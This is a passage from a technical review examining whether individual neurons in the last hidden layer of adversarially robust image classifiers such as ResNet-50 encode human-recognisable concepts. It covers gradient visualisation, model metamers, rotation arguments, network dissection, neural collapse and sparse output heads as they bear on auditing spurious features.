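The earliest evidence that the surviving patterns are visible came from input gradients. Tsipras and colleagues computed how much a small change in each pixel's value would change the loss, and displayed the results as an image with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. This image looks like noise for standard models, but for robust models it follows the edges and other visible parts of the object.

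Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient much further than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they allowed changes with a norm of up to 40, compared with 1 during training. Images altered to fool a standard model still looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those altered to fool a robust model often looked like members of another class. They describe their gradient experiments as "only exploratory".

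Ilyas and colleagues explain the gradients in a simple case. Suppose two classes are Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Dividing by the variance gives great weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, even if the classes differ little there. Robust training replaces $\Sigma$ with

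$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. The effect is to add variance in every direction, which matters most where there was little.

For example, if $\mu$ is (1, 0.3) and the two variances are 1 and 0.01, the standard gradient is (1, 30), which is 71 degrees away from the line joining the two means. With $\lambda = 1$, the variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the angle falls to 19 degrees. Moving a typical member of one class along the robust gradient brings it close to a typical member of the other. If real images behave similarly, this would explain why the attacked images resemble another class.

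### Inverting the last hidden layer

Engstrom and colleagues moved from gradients of the loss to the last hidden layer itself. Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector of all its activations. They took two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changed the first until its activations matched those of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\phi(x_1+\delta) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

For a standard ResNet-50, the search produces an image that still looks like $x_1$ but has nearly the same activations as $x_2$. The output head therefore receives almost the same input for two pictures with nothing visible in common. If the layer held a list of the visible contents of an image, such pairs should not exist.

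For a robust ResNet-50, the same search produces an image that looks like $x_2$, though not an exact copy, whether it starts from various photographs or from random noise. Engstrom and colleagues also limited how much $x_1$ could change. The standard model's activations came close to the target with only small changes to $x_1$, while the robust model's did not until the limit was far larger than the changes it had trained on. Even under a tight limit, features of the target began to appear in the robust model's image.

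The inversions also worked for images from classes absent from the training data, and for structured random patterns. The layer therefore keeps visual information beyond what the training task requires. This matters to auditors because they hope to find cues that the labels don't cover.

However, none of these results concerns single neurons, because the search that reconstructs each picture uses only the distance between two activation vectors. Rotating the layer so that each new coordinate mixed hundreds of neurons would not change any of these distances or the reconstructed pictures.

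### Maximising one neuron

The evidence for single neurons comes from a simpler search, which the auditing papers later used as their feature attack. Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps of gradient ascent to raise one neuron's activation, starting from various photographs and from noise. In the robust model, raising a given neuron's activation produced the same recognisable pattern from every starting image. The pattern was stripes for one neuron and red limbs for another. When they stopped the search as soon as the chosen neuron's activation exceeded all the others, the stripes appeared on an otherwise intact image.

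To check whether the patterns produced by gradient ascent were artefacts of the procedure, Engstrom and colleagues looked at the test photographs that activated each neuron most, and found the same patterns there. They illustrate this with two neurons chosen at random.

The same search on a standard ResNet-50 gave images that resembled the starting picture or contained patterns that were hard to make out. This problem was already familiar, and people who visualise neurons usually regularise the search, for example by randomly shifting and rotating the picture between steps or penalising images that look unnatural. Engstrom and colleagues object that the result then depends partly on the regulariser, so one cannot tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Regularisation may also hide patterns that the network uses.

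Engstrom and colleagues add that regularisation does not help enough in the last hidden layer. They reproduce visualisations of GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional network, from a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who wrote that its neurons in that layer "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". Engstrom and colleagues also used random shifts and rotations to visualise the first four last-layer neurons of VGG16, the standard architecture whose pictures they found best. The pictures look better than they do without regularisation, but they are still much harder to recognise than the robust network's. The robust network is a ResNet-50, so this comparison changes the architecture as well as the training.

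### Evidence made of pictures

Engstrom and colleagues present nearly all of this as images for the reader to judge. They did not ask people to name the patterns, and they did not report how many of the 2,048 neurons have a recognisable pattern.

The main experiments also use Restricted ImageNet, where 118 kinds of dog form a single class. The robust network there correctly classifies 92.39% of unaltered images and 81.91% of attacked images. The auditing papers rely on full ImageNet, which is harder, and the robust network there scores far lower on both. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the inversions and neuron visualisations on full ImageNet and describe the results as nearly identical, but this evidence also consists of pictures.

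Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted in their 2020 review of adversarial robustness, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rested mostly on visualisations. They knew of no formal validation and called for extensive psychophysics experiments. The first Barlow paper appeared the same year, so researchers began using robust neurons in auditing methods before anyone had done this validation.

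### Insensitive predictions and insensitive neurons

Adversarial training penalises wrong predictions, so it doesn't necessarily make the individual neurons that auditors interpret robust. Suppose that, for each class, two neurons have equal weights. A small change to the image that raises one neuron's activation and lowers the other's by the same amount leaves every logit unchanged, so the training objective does nothing to prevent it.

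Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) examined how neurons respond to adversarial images in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, which appeared before the other studies. They made ten copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with each copy altered to make a model predict a different wrong class. They then compared the real and altered images that most activated each neuron in the late layers of three standard models.

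One neuron of VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads in real photographs. Among adversarially altered images, it responded to all kinds of objects, most of which the attack had made the network misclassify as birds, but not to altered pictures of actual birds. Across neurons, Dong and colleagues found that the more specific a neuron's apparent concept, the more its response to altered images followed the predicted class instead of the content. They conclude that the neurons of standard models detect only "recurrent discriminative patches" that go with a class, not objects or parts.

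That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A network computes its prediction from its late layers, so an attack that changes the prediction has to change some of those layers' activations. The neuron in VGG-16 could still reliably detect bird heads in unaltered photographs, which are what auditors show people. The experiment does show that a neuron's top-activating photographs are not enough to establish what it responds to in general.

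Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on adversarial images with an extra term in the loss, the squared distance between an image's late-layer activations before and after the attack. They added the term because training on the outputs alone does not guarantee that the hidden activations stay stable. After fine-tuning, the real and adversarial images that most activated a neuron showed similar content. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell slightly, from 66.38% to 64.24%.

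The robust ResNet-50 that auditors use was trained without such a term. Its last hidden layer still seems fairly stable, because Engstrom and colleagues could not bring one image's activations close to another's by changing the image slightly. But they measured the distance over all neurons at once, so they could have missed a few unstable ones.

### Sharing one blind spot with people

Even a perfectly robust neuron need not respond to anything that people recognise. Adversarial training is meant to make the network insensitive to small perturbations that people also miss, but the network may still be insensitive to other changes that people notice.

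*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports a way to change the class-specific content of almost any ImageNet image or MNIST handwritten digit without changing a network's hidden activations. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), argues that robust training can make this insensitivity worse. Its simplest example is a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Small changes in brightness rarely push a pixel past the threshold, so they have little effect on the network. For the same reason, someone can draw a "4" in faint grey strokes over a "1" and the rounded image will stay the same.

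The follow-up also tested trained networks, using 100 MNIST digits altered to resemble the nearest digit of another class and shown to 40 people. When an attack changed a small number of pixels, people saw a different digit in 55% of cases. An undefended network matched the new human label on 54% of these. A network trained against small $\ell_2$ changes, the kind that auditors use, matched it on only 27%, although the alterations exceeded the limit it had trained on. A network trained against changes limited separately at each pixel matched it on 56%. Robust training therefore made some networks, but not all, less sensitive to changes that alter what people see.

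These examples are digits. For natural images, the same paper shows a photograph of a tennis ball next to a strawberry. Removing the ball takes a change of norm 23.2, while another change to the photograph, of norm 24.3, is nearly imperceptible. If the pixel scales match, both changes are about eight times the budget of 3 that the auditing models use, so those models were not trained to ignore the ball's removal.

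A related problem is that a feature can be useful and robust, in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, without being a human concept. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show formally that excessively invariant classifiers arise from "overly-robust" features in standard datasets. These features predict the label and withstand even changes that alter what the image shows. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that some very robust features may not be intuitive to humans, though they still judge robust models to be more human-aligned than standard ones.

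### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks by changing white noise until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. Engstrom and colleagues used the same inversion method, but Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories.

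For ten standard models, people's accuracy at recognising the metamers fell steadily from early to late layers and ended near chance (about 6%). The networks still classified the metamers the same way as the photographs. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in every vision model that Feather and colleagues tried, but training on random changes of the same size did not. This is the best evidence for the shared-invariance argument because it rests on measured human judgements rather than the reader's impression of a few pictures.

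Feather and colleagues also tested the concern about regularisation. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search made the metamers of a standard AlexNet, an early convolutional network, easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. Both models in this comparison had the same architecture, unlike in the comparison with GoogLeNet and VGG16.

However, the late-layer metamers of robust models remained less recognisable than photographs in every case. Feather and colleagues explain that a robust network must classify as a bird every image that people cannot distinguish from a particular photograph of a bird. The network can do this and still fail the metamer test, which requires people to recognise a bird in every image that the network cannot distinguish from the photograph, because it may treat many unrecognisable images as equivalent to the photograph.

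Among 25 adversarially trained models, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (rank correlation 0.31, $p$ = 0.099). An auditor therefore cannot assume that a more robust network will have more recognisable neurons.

The metamer results are also evidence against the strong reading of the assumption, that every neuron in the layer encodes one human concept. If each neuron responded only to its concept, an image that matched a bird photograph on every neuron would have to contain the same feathers, beak and branch, and people would probably recognise it. People often fail to recognise these images, so some neurons must be responding to something else in them. The results do not refute the weak reading, because a neuron might detect its concept reliably in photographs yet also respond to artificial patterns that no camera produces.

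Much of what the networks ignore seems peculiar to each one. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also usually failed to recognise a network's late-layer metamers, but did better when the metamers came from adversarially trained models. This suggests that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. It confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that optimising an image for several networks together, including robust ones, can produce natural-looking metamers.

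*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives a reason for caution about all such tests. It uses a gradient-free search to find images that differ as much as possible from an original but that a network treats as equivalent to it. For the late layers of standard models, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised gradient-based metamers. A network evidently treats both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the original, and the search method affects which kind a researcher finds.

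### Another explanation for clear gradients

Nearly all the pictures in this literature come from following gradients, so it matters why some gradients are clear. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that does not mention human perception. They treat natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, such as a bird with a slightly longer beak, while moving off it adds something like static.

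Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for one class, $u$ a small random change, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that points away from the surface. For very small $u$, the output changes by $\nabla f \cdot u$, and it follows that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity is to static. The right side measures how much of its gradient looks like static. So a network has clean gradients exactly when it ignores static much more than it ignores natural variation.

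Robust training treats all directions alike, but it can still have this effect because the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart and needs none to static. Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues support this explanation but do not prove it. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with three methods, at many strengths, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. They compared each model's gradients with those of a diffusion model, which has learned what natural images look like.

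As the networks were trained to be more robust, they first became less sensitive to static, and their gradients became more natural. Beyond some point they also lost sensitivity to natural variation. Their accuracy then dropped sharply, and their gradients became less natural again. Very robust models showed the same decline on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, the gradients of existing robust models kept improving as robustness increased, so there is no sign that the usual perturbation budget of 3 is too large.

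Two of the three methods, gradient-norm regularisation and randomised smoothing, use no adversarial examples. This seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that random changes gave no benefit. The amount of noise may explain the difference. They kept their random changes as small as the adversarial ones, and random noise that small barely affects a network.

Srinivas and colleagues studied the outputs for whole classes, but the formula also applies to a single neuron. If a neuron's gradient lies along the surface of natural images, every step of a feature attack makes the picture a little more like some natural image, whatever the neuron responds to. A clear picture is therefore weaker evidence of a single concept than it seems. A neuron that responds to both stripes and sand might produce clean stripes from one photograph and clean sand from another. Engstrom and colleagues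 partly guarded against this by using several starting images, but they could show results for only a small selection of neurons.

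## Why single neurons, and why the layer before the output

Adversarial training may explain why the last hidden layer as a whole encodes things that people can see, but not why those things should correspond to individual neurons rather than to other directions in the layer.

### The same logit from different neurons

In a toy network, the last hidden layer has only two neurons, one that detects stripes and one that detects water. An image gives them activations of 2 and 1, respectively. A class with weights of 1 and 0.5 on these neurons and no bias then has a logit of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

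Now treat each pair of numbers as an arrow on a sheet of paper and rotate both arrows by 45 degrees. The activations become (0.71, 2.12), the weights become (0.35, 1.06), and the logit is still 2.5:

| Coordinate | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| water | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stripes minus water, divided by √2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| stripes plus water, divided by √2 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.25 |

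The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, but an auditor who ranked its coordinates by importance would start with the sum of stripes and water. That coordinate responds to both zebras and lakes, so the auditor would probably call it polysemantic.

The same holds for 2,048 neurons. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, so for every image and every class

$$(Qw_k)^\top (Q\phi(x)) = w_k^\top Q^\top Q\,\phi(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x)$$

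The rotated network makes the same predictions as the original, including on attacked images, so we cannot use accuracy or robustness to determine whether the neurons are more meaningful than any other set of axes.

Rotation also preserves distances between activation vectors, so the inversion experiments of Engstrom and colleagues support claims about the representation as a whole but not about its individual neurons. Maximising a single coordinate can provide evidence about neurons, because the result depends on the choice of axes. But Engstrom and colleagues compared their robust network's neurons with those of a standard network. Showing that neurons are special would require comparing them with other directions in the same robust network.

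There is reason to think that those other directions might look good too. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$|v^\top\phi(x+\delta) - v^\top\phi(x)| \le \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

If a small change to the image barely moves the layer's activations as a whole, it barely moves them along any direction. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation for clean gradients also applies to any direction, because a direction's gradient is a weighted sum of the neurons' gradients. If those all lie along the surface of natural images, so does their sum. A random mixture of robust neurons could therefore produce clean pictures too, so robustness doesn't justify choosing single neurons.

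### Why the axes are not arbitrary

The usual reply is that the network processes its neurons differently from other directions. In ResNet-50, the step just before the averaging is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which acts on each coordinate separately and replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose the values entering a ReLU are (2, −1). The ReLU turns them into (2, 0), and a rotation by 45 degrees then gives (1.41, 1.41). Rotating first gives (2.12, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, later layers may not be able to undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. Rotating activations can also give negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs. For example, the same rotation turns (1, 2) into (−0.71, 2.12).

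Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the neuron axes special. They contrast this with a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. One can multiply all the lists by a random invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, and the model will behave as before, so there is no reason to ask what the third number in the list means. The question makes sense in a layer with a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues stress that a neuron there may still not correspond to a single feature, because features often fail to line up with the axes.

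Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made the argument precise. They asked which invertible matrices $A$ one can apply before an activation function $\sigma$ and reproduce with some matrix $B$ after it:

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Without an activation function, every invertible matrix is a symmetry of the layer. With ReLU, the only symmetries are matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. These matrices all map the set of neuron axes onto itself. Godfrey and colleagues prove that no finite set of rays pointing in other directions is preserved by all of them, so the symmetries of a ReLU layer single out its neurons.

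They also checked this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one hidden layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better after they reordered and rescaled the neurons than after they applied a random rotation.

The theorem is about what a ReLU network can compute, and Godfrey and colleagues offer it only as a potential justification for studying neurons. It doesn't explain why training would align a concept with a single neuron. One plausible reason is that a ReLU can act as a threshold. A network with one neuron for stripes can set that neuron to zero whenever the evidence for stripes is faint, but no single ReLU can do this if stripes are spread over forty neurons.

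This argument is weaker for the last hidden layer than for the layers before it. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry activations unchanged to the next ReLU. In the middle of the network, these activations have a ReLU on both sides. After the last block, only the ReLU before the averaging distinguishes the neurons from other directions, because the averaging works equally well in rotated coordinates and the output head can absorb any rotation into its weights.

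### Random directions in ordinary networks

The earliest test found no advantage for single neurons over random directions in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated single neurons and the images that most activated random directions. They tested a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using images that the networks had not trained on. In both cases, the images for a random direction seemed to share a property, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit, just as the images for a neuron did. They concluded that "the natural basis", meaning the single neurons, "is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer.

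Szegedy and colleagues reached this conclusion by looking only at rows of about ten images from the very top of each ranking. They did not measure how consistent the rows were.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the looking with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they took its feature maps over the whole collection, kept the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and enlarged the result to the size of the image. They then compared these regions $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ marked for each concept $c$:

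$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over images. If the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area for some concept, they counted the neuron as a detector of the concept with the best score. The threshold is generous, though they report that changing it did not affect how networks compared with each other.

They applied the method to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which has 256 neurons, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. Then they rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes moved further from the neurons.

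Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended the experiment to two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. They applied ten random rotations to each network's activations, which also reduced the number of detectors. To check that the rotation had not destroyed information, they retrained the upper layers of a places network on the rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers on the original activations.

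One of their examples helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. A random combination of neurons seemed to detect heads, and the images that activated it most looked very consistent. Over the whole collection, however, it matched heads less well than the best single neuron did. Top images can look coherent even if a direction is a poor detector, so a count over all images is the better test. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the source of Engstrom and colleagues' GoogLeNet pictures, is consistent with both studies. It reports that random directions in GoogLeNet often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

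Godfrey and colleagues used the same count to test whether ReLU is responsible. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotating the layer reduced the share of interpretable coordinates, as it had in AlexNet. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. It classified about as well, with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but rotation did not change its share of interpretable coordinates. In a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased the share.

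This is the best evidence for the single neuron as a unit, because it ties the advantage of neurons to a specific part of the architecture that the auditors' robust ResNet-50 also has. However, the two ResNets differed in more than the ReLU, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified one themselves and downloaded the weights of the other.

All of these comparisons are weak tests, since a random rotation mixes every neuron with every other. Neurons can do much better than random directions and still do worse than well-chosen ones. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered the activation vectors from an early layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. The five images that most activated a cluster direction resembled each other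 more than the five that most activated a neuron. They measured resemblance automatically and chose an early layer because the measure agreed best with human judgements there, so the result may not carry over to the last hidden layer.

### Deleting the neurons that look at the background

An auditor who finds a spurious neuron may want to delete it. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a new linear head on each. They don't report that any of the three was adversarially trained.

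For every neuron, Darbinyan and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel influenced its activation. They scored each neuron by subtracting the average influence of background pixels from the average influence of bird pixels, so neurons with high scores respond mainly to the bird. They kept only the highest-scoring neurons and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst.

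| Input to the linear head (ResNet-50) | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 2,048 neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| the 100 neurons that respond most to the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| the 300 best coordinates after a random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| learned combinations of neurons that predict the bird | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| all neurons, trained on data without the spurious correlation | 92.3% | 82.9% |

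Deleting neurons helped, but deleting coordinates after a random rotation did not. The 300 best rotated coordinates gave a lower worst-group accuracy than all 2,048 neurons. (The second and third rows of the table use different numbers of coordinates, but the rotated layer also did worse than the original at equal numbers, up to about 250.) So the background lines up with the neurons to some extent. But deleting neurons closed only a third of the gap between the ordinary head and the one trained on data without the correlation, while the combinations learned by a linear autoencoder closed about four-fifths of it. The autoencoder re-expresses the layer's activations as separate parts for the bird, the background and everything else.

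The difference between a third and four-fifths reflects the information each method used as well as the choice of axes. The autoencoder trained with background labels, on data in which every combination of bird and background was equally common, while the deletion method used only masks of the birds. Still, Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that the alignment is too weak for deleting individual coordinates to remove spurious features.

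Partial alignment may be enough for an audit. An auditor can learn that water matters from a neuron that responds mostly to water, even if other neurons carry some information about it. Partial alignment is a greater problem for a repair that removes the neuron, because the head can still recover information about water from the neurons that remain.

RegNetY, a large convolutional network, behaved like ResNet-50. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, deleting neurons made the results worse, and a rotation changed little. This fits what Godfrey and colleagues found, since DINOv2 does not end in a ReLU, but DINOv2 was also trained differently from the other two networks.

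### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared neurons with random directions in an adversarially trained network, although recent work may include such a test. Dong and colleagues came close when they counted the neurons that matched Broden's concepts in their adversarially trained networks. They found that these matches held up better on adversarial images than the matches in ordinary networks did. But they compared one network's neurons with another's, without testing other directions in the same layer.

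The experiment would not be hard. One could rotate the last hidden layer of the auditors' robust ResNet-50, make heat maps and feature attacks for some of the rotated coordinates, and mix them with those for neurons. Crowd workers who did not know which was which could then describe what each coordinate or neuron detects. If they found the rotated coordinates as clear as the neurons, the labels in *Salient ImageNet* would reflect properties of the layer and the images, and the layer's neurons would be no better than any other axes.

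The results so far allow for either outcome. The robust ResNet-50 has the same ReLUs as the ordinary one, so its neurons probably have some advantage over random directions. But robust training may make random directions easier to recognise, for the reasons given above, which would narrow the gap. The five images workers saw for each neuron also came from a single class, so they would have had something in common whatever the direction.

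### The layer next to the output

Auditors choose the last hidden layer because its neurons add directly to each logit, because each neuron has a feature map, and because late layers are supposed to encode more abstract features than early ones.

Nearly every classifier has additive logits, since most end in a linear head, but fewer have feature maps right before that head. AlexNet and VGG16 pass their last feature maps through two fully connected layers before the output head. Every neuron in those layers takes input from the whole image, so the neurons next to the output have no map to lay over the image. ResNet-50 only averages its last feature maps before the head, which makes it unusually convenient for this kind of audit.

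There is good evidence that features become more abstract with depth. Zhou and colleagues report what human raters found in each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. In the first layer, 57 of 96 neurons had descriptions that raters accepted as valid, and 55 of those descriptions were for colours or textures. In the fifth and last layer, 194 of 256 neurons had valid descriptions, and 114 of those were for objects. People also agreed more about the last layer, accepting 91% of the descriptions other people had written for its neurons, compared with 82% in the first. The automatic count showed the same trend towards objects and scenes in VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

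However, pictures of what activates GoogLeNet's neurons become less clear at the end of the network. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows textures in the first layers, then parts of objects. A layer in the middle has detectors for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes, and the article recommends it as the best place to start exploring. A little later, there are neurons for particular kinds of snout, along with the first neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The pictures are "mostly nonsensical collages" in the last layer before the averaging, which is in the same position as the layer that auditors use.

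The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested neurons on photographs, whereas the pictures in *Feature Visualization* are synthetic. As with model metamers, a neuron may be reliable on photographs and still respond more strongly to an artificial pattern. Robust training is meant to prevent this, and Engstrom and colleagues found that it largely does. For feature attacks, the choice of layer therefore depends on using a robust network. In an ordinary network, the synthetic pictures would be a reason to choose a layer further from the output.

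### Neural collapse

Another objection is that the last hidden layer may be too close to the output. Its function is to make the classes easy to separate, and a layer that did this perfectly would encode only the class.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks approach this state if training continues long after they classify almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven datasets, including ImageNet. Write $\mu_k$ for the average activation vector of class $k$, $\mu$ for the average over all classes, and $C$ for the number of classes. As training went on, four things happened together:

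- The activations of all training images in a class moved towards the class average, so $\phi(x) \to \mu_k$.
- The centred averages $\mu_k - \mu$ became equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached $-1/(C-1)$. With 1,000 classes, they would be almost perpendicular.
- The head's weight vector for each class came to point in the same direction as $\mu_k - \mu$.
- The network's decision came to be the same as picking the class with the nearest average.

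Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse and count better interpretability among its benefits, because the geometry is simple. But full collapse would be a serious problem for an auditor, because each neuron would have the same activation for every training image in a class. If a water neuron's average over drakes were 1.5, its activation would be 1.5 for every drake in the training set, including one in a car park. An auditor could not use it to sort the drakes by how much water surrounds them. The spuriosity score would also be undefined, because it divides by the neuron's standard deviation within the class, which would be zero.

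Collapse would also make a gallery of top images worthless as evidence. All images of a class would have the same activation, $v^\top\mu_k$, along any direction $v$. The top images would all come from the class with the highest value, so they would look coherent for any choice of $v$. Partial collapse has some of this effect, and may partly explain why random directions looked meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues.

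Neural collapse also doesn't give individual neurons a special role. The definition Papyan and colleagues use allows the arrangement of class averages to have any orientation within the layer, so it doesn't have to line up with the axes, which correspond to single neurons.

Adversarial training does not prevent this collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet for long enough to fit the training data completely. Standard networks collapsed, but a small targeted attack moved an image's activations almost exactly to the average of the target class. Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, and the activations of clean and attacked images gathered around the same class averages, though with more spread within each class. TRADES, another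 robust training method, trains on clean images and adds a penalty if the predictions change under attack. It produced much less collapse, even though its networks fitted the data just as well.

The robust ResNet-50 that auditors use is probably far from this state. Papyan and colleagues date the start of the final phase on ImageNet to the point where training accuracy reaches 99.6%. The robust network has low accuracy on test images, so it is unlikely to have fitted its attacked training images that well. The audits also suggest that the layer has not collapsed. When a class's images are ranked by a spurious neuron, the accuracy of other classifiers differs between the two ends of the ranking. If the layer had collapsed, the ranking would be close to random, and accuracy would be about equal at both ends.

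Still, a longer training run or an easier dataset could bring a robust network much closer to collapse. This would not show up as a drop in accuracy, because Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as the networks collapsed. An auditor who trains a new robust model should check how much the neurons' activations still vary within each class.

### Dense and sparse output heads

Reading a classification as a list of reasons also requires the list to be short. An ordinary output head is dense, meaning that it gives all 2,048 neurons some weight for every class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* measures how much this matters. For each class, it restricts the head to the ten neurons with the largest weights, or to all the others, and records the accuracy on ImageNet. It does this both for the dense head and for a sparse one fitted to the same layer:

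| Network and head | All neurons | Top ten per class | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Standard, sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Robust, dense | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Robust, sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

With a dense head, the robust network loses more than half of its accuracy when it can use only the top ten neurons for each class. It is more accurate when it uses only the other 2,038. The standard network depends less on its many minor neurons. Robust training may therefore make single neurons easier to recognise but spread the evidence for each class over more of them, so that any short list of neurons leaves out more of that evidence.

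These figures are relevant to *Salient ImageNet*, which keeps five neurons per class from a dense robust head. The comparison is not exact, because Singla and Feizi rank neurons by weight times average activation, which may select more important neurons. But a class whose top five neurons are all core could easily depend on spurious neurons ranked lower.

To make a head sparse, the paper freezes the network and fits new weights with a penalty called the elastic net:

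$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|w\|_1\right)$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This term pushes small weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. On ImageNet, about 20 neurons per class were enough for an accurate head.

Unlike the logit, this penalty depends on the axes. In the two-neuron example, the squares of the weights add up to 1.25 both before and after the rotation, but the absolute values add up to 1.5 before and 1.41 after. A sparse head therefore does best if the evidence for each class already lies along a few neurons. Fitting sparse heads to a robust layer before and after a random rotation would test whether it does, with little compute and no human judges.

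The paper also tested whether people can use such a short list. Crowd workers saw pictures of five randomly chosen neurons that the head used for some class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the network would rate as most likely to belong to the class. They were correct in 63.02% of 1,000 tasks with the sparse head, compared with 35.61% with the dense head and the 33.33% expected from guessing.

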